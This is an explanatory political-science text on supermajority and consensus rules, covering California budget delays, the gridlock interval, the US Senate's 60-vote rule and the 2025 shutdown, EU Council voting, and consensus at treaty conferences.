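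The fiscal year starts on 1 July, so a budget is on time in practice if the governor signs it by 30 June. The counts in the table are based on the dates in the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *California State Budget History*.

| Budgets adopted in | Threshold | Passed by 15 June | In force by 30 June | Longest delay after 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1979 | Two-thirds | 1 of 9 (deadline began in 1971) | 8 of 15 | 13 days |
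| 1980–2010 | Two-thirds | 4 of 31 | 9 of 31 | 100 days |
| 2011–2024 | Simple majority | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 1 day |

(The Legislative Analyst’s Office counts one more on-time budget before 2010, apparently because legislators passed the 2009 budget in February and then had to rewrite it in July.)

The improvement is large, but the threshold can't fully explain the delays. The same two-thirds rule produced short delays in the 1970s and very long ones after 1990 (first two rows). According to Capitol Weekly's *Political peril looms in*, approving the budget was almost routine for most of seven decades. Cummins (2012) found in *An Empirical Analysis of California Budget Gridlock* that legislators were late in adopting 44% of the budgets from 1950 to 2008, and that political and economic conditions, tax policy and voters' ballot measures lengthened the delays.

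One-party control is another possible explanation for the improvement. Democrats have held the governorship and both houses since January 2011, whereas Republican governors had faced Democratic legislatures for most of the previous three decades. But Democrats also controlled all three under the two-thirds rule in 15 of the years in the table, and only 7 of those budgets were in force by 30 June. In the other 31 years, 10 were. One-party control seems to have helped a little under the old threshold, and much more once the governing party could pass a budget without the opposition.

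Governors of both parties struggled to pass budgets on time under the two-thirds rule. Fowler and Rudnik calculate in *Punctuality is for the Bored* that Gray Davis, the last Democratic governor under the rule, had two of his five budgets on time, and that the average was 25 days late. His Republican successor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, had one of seven on time, and the average was 44 days late.

The on-time budgets since 2018 are weaker evidence than they look, because Democrats have held around three quarters of the seats in each house and could have met the old threshold alone. The budgets of 2011, 2012, 2015 and 2016 are more informative, because Democrats then had a majority but less than two-thirds. All four were in force by 30 June. At the earlier rate of 7 in 15, the chance of four out of four being on time would be about 5%, but four budgets is a small sample.

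Proposition 56, which voters rejected in 2004, would probably have worked as well. It would have set the threshold at 55%, or 22 senators and 44 Assembly members, and Democrats then had 25 and 48. When a party votes as a bloc, lowering q matters only if it takes q below the size of the bloc, and how far below makes no difference.

Economic recovery is a weaker explanation for the on-time budgets. The 2020 budget took effect on 29 June, in the middle of the pandemic, and the legislature passed the 2024 budget on time despite a deficit that Walters (2024) put at $44.9 billion.

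The effect of threatening legislators' pay is harder to separate from that of the threshold, since both changes came in the same measure. The threat had one early success in June 2011, when the state controller, John Chiang, stopped legislators' pay because he judged that their first budget did not balance. They passed a new one within two weeks. The Los Angeles Times' *Proposition 25 proves its worth* (2011) called the pay rule a "sharp prod". But a judge ruled the following year that the controller had no such authority. IVN's *Proposition 25* (2012) criticised the ruling as the end of any credible enforcement. Legislators can now protect their pay by passing any budget by 15 June.

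The Los Angeles Times' *Sacramento lawmakers aren't fooling anyone with California's budget charade* (2023) describes a "paycheck" budget that passes on time and leaves disputed items to later bills, some as late as September. So the pay rule probably explains the 15 June column of the table, and the lower threshold explains more of the 30 June column. New York has withheld legislators' pay during late budgets since the late 1990s, but its budgets still came late every year until 2004.

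Decisiveness has improved, but by less than the table suggests, because part of the argument has moved to the summer. In 2026 the legislature passed its own version on 15 June and an agreed package on 29 June, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026). Under the old rule, the state left suppliers unpaid for weeks, and in 2009 it issued IOUs.

Whether the budgets are better depends on the measure of quality. Under the two-thirds rule, holdouts could ask for projects in their districts, so the threshold meant to restrain spending could raise it. The Tax Policy Center cites a 2015 study of state data from 1970 to 2007 that found supermajority rules tended to increase spending in states with many legislative districts. Small items persist under simple majority, however. The 2026–27 budget contained more than 250 new discretionary ones, with a median of about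 $5 million. The new rule is also worse for those outvoted. The Los Angeles Times columnist who welcomed the change in 2011 complained in 2023 that Democrats now ignore Republicans and that the budget veers too far left as a result.

### Late budgets across the states

Andersen, Lassen and Nielsen (2010), in *Late Budgets*, collected the signing dates of budgets in 48 US states from 1988 to 2007. Of these budgets, 167 (23%) were late, by 31 days on average. They model delay as a waiting contest between two parties that each have a veto, and predict longer delays when the parties have more to disagree about.

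Andersen and colleagues found that party control and the economy mattered most. Divided government, in which no single party holds the governorship and both houses, raised the probability of a late budget by about 15 percentage points and lengthened negotiations by about two weeks. A one-point rise in the unemployment rate raised the probability by about 8 points and added about a week. They found no sign in any of their analyses that supermajority requirements made budgets later. The Tax Policy Center reached the same conclusion in its review, but the 2012 study it cites may be the same one, since Andersen and colleagues published their final version that year.

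That finding doesn't contradict California's experience as much as it seems to, because a high threshold does little harm where one party can reach it alone or where the parties agree. Only Arkansas, California and Rhode Island required a supermajority throughout the period, and none changed its rule, so the finding comes from comparing these three states with the rest. Democrats held more than two-thirds of the seats in Arkansas and Rhode Island for most of those years and could meet the threshold alone. *State Budgetary Delays in an Era of Party Polarization* (Birkhead, 2016) also identifies Rhode Island as a state whose parties are ideologically close.

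Simple majority rule doesn't prevent delay. Neither New York nor Pennsylvania is on the Tax Policy Center's list of supermajority states. New York missed its deadline for 38 of 59 budgets between 1961 and 2019, according to *The Impact of Nonpartisan Fiscal Institutions on Budgetary Delay* (Emrich 2020), and Pennsylvania has enacted seven budgets more than 100 days late (Altoona Mirror 2026). Pennsylvania's five earliest budgets all came when Republicans held the governorship and both houses.

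The threshold q counts votes within one chamber, but a budget normally needs a majority in each house and the governor's signature. If three different people controlled those three decisions, the real rule would be unanimity with n = 3, whereas one party controlling them all reduces n to 1. Kirkland and Phillips (2018) compared states where elections had narrowly produced divided government with states that had narrowly avoided it, which makes the two groups alike in most other ways. They found that divided government causes delay, especially when stalemate does politicians little harm.

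The default matters too. Andersen and colleagues found that governors signed budgets two to three weeks earlier in states where a late budget would shut down services. They warn against reading too much into this, since a state that has never had a late budget can threaten dire consequences at little risk. Louk and Gamage (2015), in *Preventing Government Shutdowns*, argue for default budgets that would take effect automatically if legislators failed to agree. The Volcker Alliance's *Fuss Budgeting* suggests the opposite, a default so unpleasant to both parties that they would have to negotiate. A mild default protects the public from deadlock but makes deadlock easier to accept for the party that prefers the default, so it suits groups that often fail to agree whatever the penalty.

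### The gridlock interval

Legislatures can rarely put off a budget for long. But most laws stay in force until somebody changes them, so a higher threshold protects existing law. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Keith Krehbiel worked out how much protection it gives.

Suppose 100 senators are deciding how strictly to regulate banks, and their favourite policies lie at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. Each senator votes for a bill if it is closer to their favourite than the existing law is. The law stands at 45, and somebody proposes a stricter one.

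With q = 51, the bill needs the votes of senators 50 to 100. Senator 50 is the most reluctant of these and accepts anything between 45 and 55, so the bill passes. With q = 60, it needs senators 41 to 100. But senators 1 to 41 all want a looser law than the current one, so they vote no and the bill gets at most 59 votes. A bill to loosen the law also fails, since everyone above 45 opposes it.

The *gridlock interval* is the range of existing policies that no bill can change. It runs from senator 101 − q to senator q, because a move to the right needs the consent of senator 101 − q and a move to the left needs the consent of senator q. With q = 51 it runs only from senator 50 to senator 51, and with q = 60 it runs from senator 41 to senator 60.

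A high threshold also makes some of the changes that do pass smaller. If the law stands at 38, a simple majority can move it to the middle of the chamber. With q = 60, senator 41 is only three points from the existing law and will accept nothing beyond 44.

The width of the interval depends on how far apart the members are. In the last column of the table, 47 senators are spread evenly between 0 and 30 and the other 53 between 70 and 100.

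| Threshold q (n = 100) | Senators at the two ends of the interval | Width, views evenly spread | Width, two separate parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50th and 51st | 1 | 0.6 |
| 60 | 41st and 60th | 19 | 51 |
| 67 | 34th and 67th | 33 | 59 |

When the parties move apart, the interval under simple majority hardly changes, because the senators at both ends belong to the larger party. With q = 60 it almost triples, because its ends are in different parties. This plausibly explains why the same two-thirds rule caused California little trouble for decades and then a great deal.

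Krehbiel also included the president, whose veto stands unless two-thirds of each house override it. If the president's favourite policy is at 20, any move to the right needs the 67 senators from 34 upwards, so the interval grows to 34–60. This assumes that policies vary along a single dimension. If senators can trade a concession on banks for one on farm subsidies, some policies inside the interval can move.

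### The Senate's 60 votes

The US Senate passes bills by simple majority, but ending debate on most of them takes 60 of the 100 senators. This lets 41 senators block a bill by preventing a vote, a tactic known as the filibuster. The main exception is reconciliation, a procedure that allows certain tax and spending bills to pass with only a simple majority. Republicans used it to pass President Trump's tax and spending law in July 2025, when the vice president broke a 50–50 tie.

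Annual spending bills still need 60 votes in the Senate. On 30 September 2025 a bill to keep the government open for seven more weeks got 55, and funding ran out that night. Republicans held 53 seats, and most Democrats refused to support the bill unless it extended health insurance subsidies that were about to expire. The Senate failed to advance the bill 14 times before eight members of the Democratic caucus agreed to a deal, which cleared the threshold on 9 November with 60 votes. The shutdown ended three days later. It had lasted 43 days, longer than any before it.

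The threshold was a direct cause of the shutdown. Republicans also controlled the House and the presidency, so with q = 51 the bill would have passed before the money ran out. A waiting contest delayed the deal, as each side expected the other to give way first. The gridlock interval doesn't explain the delay, because the default when funding lapses is a closed government, which nearly all senators like less than a compromise. Krehbiel's model, like any model in which members simply compare a bill with the default, would predict a quick deal.

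The deal included a later vote on health insurance, and in December the Senate voted on two rival plans, one Democratic and one Republican. Each got 51 votes. Under simple majority, either could have passed the Senate, and the order of voting might have determined which one did. With q = 60, neither passed, and the subsidies expired.

Congress usually passes its spending bills late. Fowler and Rudnik report that between 1994 and 2014, presidents signed 74% of them after the fiscal year had started. Congress usually avoids a shutdown by passing a temporary extension, which can get 60 votes in the Senate because it favours neither party much. The Volcker Alliance points out that members of Congress are still paid during a shutdown, although their staff are not. California's legislators lose their pay when the state budget is late.

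During the shutdown, Trump urged Republican senators to abolish the 60-vote rule. Their leader, John Thune, refused, and the shutdown ended with the rule in place. A simple majority of senators can change how the Senate applies its rules, and did so for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. The 60-vote threshold therefore lasts only while at least half the senators want it. Senators who expect to be in the minority one day have a reason to keep it.

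### The EU Council

The Council of the European Union, in which the 27 national governments vote on laws, applies two thresholds. A proposal from the European Commission passes if at least 55% of the governments (15 of 27) vote for it and their countries have at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a no. A blocking group must include at least four countries, so Germany, France and Italy can't stop a law that all the others support, even though they have nearly 47% of the population.

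Earlier treaties gave each government a fixed number of votes. In 1958, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A Commission proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. The six members could produce 64 combinations of yes and no votes, and 14 of these pass the proposal. In eight of the 14, all three large countries vote yes. In the other six, two large countries vote yes along with Belgium and the Netherlands. Coleman's power to act, which treats every combination as equally likely, is therefore 14/64, or about 22%.

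Richard Baldwin and Mika Widgrén published the same calculation for later treaties in the early 2000s, including the formula that the EU now uses.

| Rule | Members | Threshold | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1958 | 6 | 12 of 17 votes (71%) | 21.9% |
| From 1973 | 9 | 41 of 58 votes (71%) | 14.7% |
| From 1986 | 12 | 54 of 76 votes (71%) | 9.8% |
| From 1995 | 15 | 62 of 87 votes (71%) | 7.8% |
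| Treaty of Nice | 27 | 255 of 345 votes (74%), with conditions on states and population | About 2% |
| Treaty of Lisbon | 27 | 55% of states and 65% of population | About 13% |

The required share of votes stayed at 71% from 1958 to 1995, but a proposal's chance of passing fell by almost two thirds because of the group-size effect described earlier. A proposal was about six times as likely to pass under the Lisbon Treaty as under the Nice Treaty.

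These figures don't predict how often real proposals pass. The Council went on legislating under the Nice rules despite a supposed success rate of 2%. The Commission doesn't propose laws at random, governments' interests overlap, and ministers usually keep amending a text until it has enough support. Studies of the Council's records have generally found that about four fifths of the decisions that could go to a majority vote pass with no government voting against. The threshold still affects the result, because a government that knows it would lose has a reason to settle for a small concession, while one with a veto can wait for a large one.

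Governments keep that veto over tax, foreign policy, sanctions, the admission of new members and the EU's long-term budget. Unanimity among 27 governments is hard to reach even when they mostly agree. If each independently supports a proposal with probability 0.95, there is a 25% chance that all 27 support it and a 61% chance that at least 26 do. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) quotes a 2019 European Commission complaint that unanimity had blocked key proposals on growth and tax fairness "for years".

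In the summer of 2025, Slovakia held up the EU's 18th package of sanctions against Russia for several weeks while it sought guarantees about its gas supply, then dropped its objection in July. This looks like the commitment tactic described in the section on bargaining.

Other governments have responded by changing which rule applies. The EU's ban on Russian gas imports would have needed unanimity if it had been proposed as a sanction. The Commission proposed it as a trade and energy law instead, and the Council adopted it by qualified majority in January 2026, with Hungary and Slovakia voting against.

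Changing the default can have the same effect. The EU had frozen about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets under sanctions that lapsed every six months unless all 27 governments renewed them, so any one government could have released the money by not agreeing to renew. In December 2025 the Council used an emergency economic power, which needs only a qualified majority, to keep the assets frozen indefinitely. A government that wants to release them now has to persuade others to vote for their release.

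A group can also reach unanimity by exempting members who object or by deciding while they are out of the room. A few days later EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on terms that exempted Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from any cost. Such exemptions make agreement easier, but the other countries then carry a larger share. In December 2023 Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister, left the room while the other 26 leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine, so the decision was unanimous among those present.

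Each of these methods relies on lawyers finding a suitable power in the treaties, and the EU's court may reject their interpretation of it. The methods also weaken the protection that persuaded some countries to accept the treaties.

### Treaty talks by consensus

Most treaty conferences decide by consensus, which usually means that the chair adopts a text if no state formally objects. This rule is close to q = n, but it gives the chair some discretion. At the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in 2009, a handful of states objected to the final accord, and the conference took note of it instead of adopting it. A year later in Cancún, only Bolivia objected. The chair, Patricia Espinosa, ruled that consensus did not give one country a veto and declared the text adopted.

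The climate conferences use consensus partly because states have never agreed on a voting rule. The draft rules of procedure contain one, but it has never come into force, because adopting it requires consensus and states have disputed it since the 1990s.

Conference deadlines are soft, and under a soft deadline a single objector more often causes delay than permanent deadlock. When a conference overruns, delegates usually stay for another day or so, and if they still disagree, the question returns a year later. The World Trade Organization works in a similar way. Miettinen and Vanberg note that it missed a December 2002 deadline for a decision on patents and medicines because one member prevented consensus. It reached a decision the following August. Finland and Sweden both eventually joined NATO, after Turkey and Hungary had delayed their entry.

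A consensus rule can be blamed for the failure of talks only if some text on the table would have passed with a lower threshold. In March 2013, for example, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Five days later its supporters put the same text to the UN General Assembly, which did not require consensus and adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

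At the climate conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, more than 80 countries called for a plan to move away from fossil fuels, but the final decision didn't mention one. Those countries made up only about two fifths of the roughly 194 in the talks. Some of the others may have silently supported the plan, but on the public evidence even a simple majority rule might not have produced it, and the disagreement would have remained under any threshold.

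The talks on plastic pollution fall in between. In 2022 the UN's environment assembly asked for a treaty by the end of 2024. Negotiators failed to reach a deal by that deadline in Busan, South Korea, and failed again in Geneva in August 2025. A short session in February 2026 did little more than elect a new chair. The main dispute is whether to limit plastic production or only deal with waste. About 100 countries backed limits on production in Busan, while a smaller group that included large oil producers opposed them. Around 180 countries took part, so 100 would be enough under simple majority but about 20 short of two-thirds.

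The plastics negotiators also disagreed about the voting threshold. Their provisional rules allow a two-thirds vote if all efforts at consensus fail, but several states, including oil producers, have contested that provision since 2023, and nobody has tested it. Supporters of production limits may have avoided forcing a vote partly because losing would show how far short of two-thirds they are.

### Consent and compliance

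The main defence of consensus is that no world government can enforce a treaty. A parliament can make outvoted citizens pay a tax, but a state that loses a vote at a conference can usually decline to join the treaty. The Arms Trade Treaty passed easily, but Russia, one of the largest arms exporters, has not joined it, and the United States signed but never ratified it. A lower threshold makes a text easier to adopt, but that helps little if the text needs the cooperation of the states that voted no.

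States may also be more likely to follow a rule they accepted, because they had a chance to remove whatever they couldn't accept. Most states comply with most of their treaties, but George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that this often means only that the treaties require little beyond what their members would have done anyway. If they are right, consensus can raise compliance by weakening the rules. The compliance rate alone is then a misleading measure of quality, because a treaty that every member obeys may cut pollution less than a stricter one that a tenth of its members break.

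Majority decisions can also work between states. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets two-thirds of its members tighten the schedule for chemicals it already controls, and the change binds the rest. In practice, members have made these changes by consensus, with the vote as a last resort. This resembles the EU Council's practice and suggests that a threshold below unanimity can speed up agreement even when no one calls a vote.

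A majority of EU states has also overruled a minority on something the minority cared about. In September 2015 the Council voted to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states, over the opposition of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Hungary took none, and the Czech Republic took only a few. Poland had voted for the plan, but a new government took office there two months later and refused to carry it out. In 2020 the EU's court ruled that all three countries had broken the law, but the scheme had long since ended.
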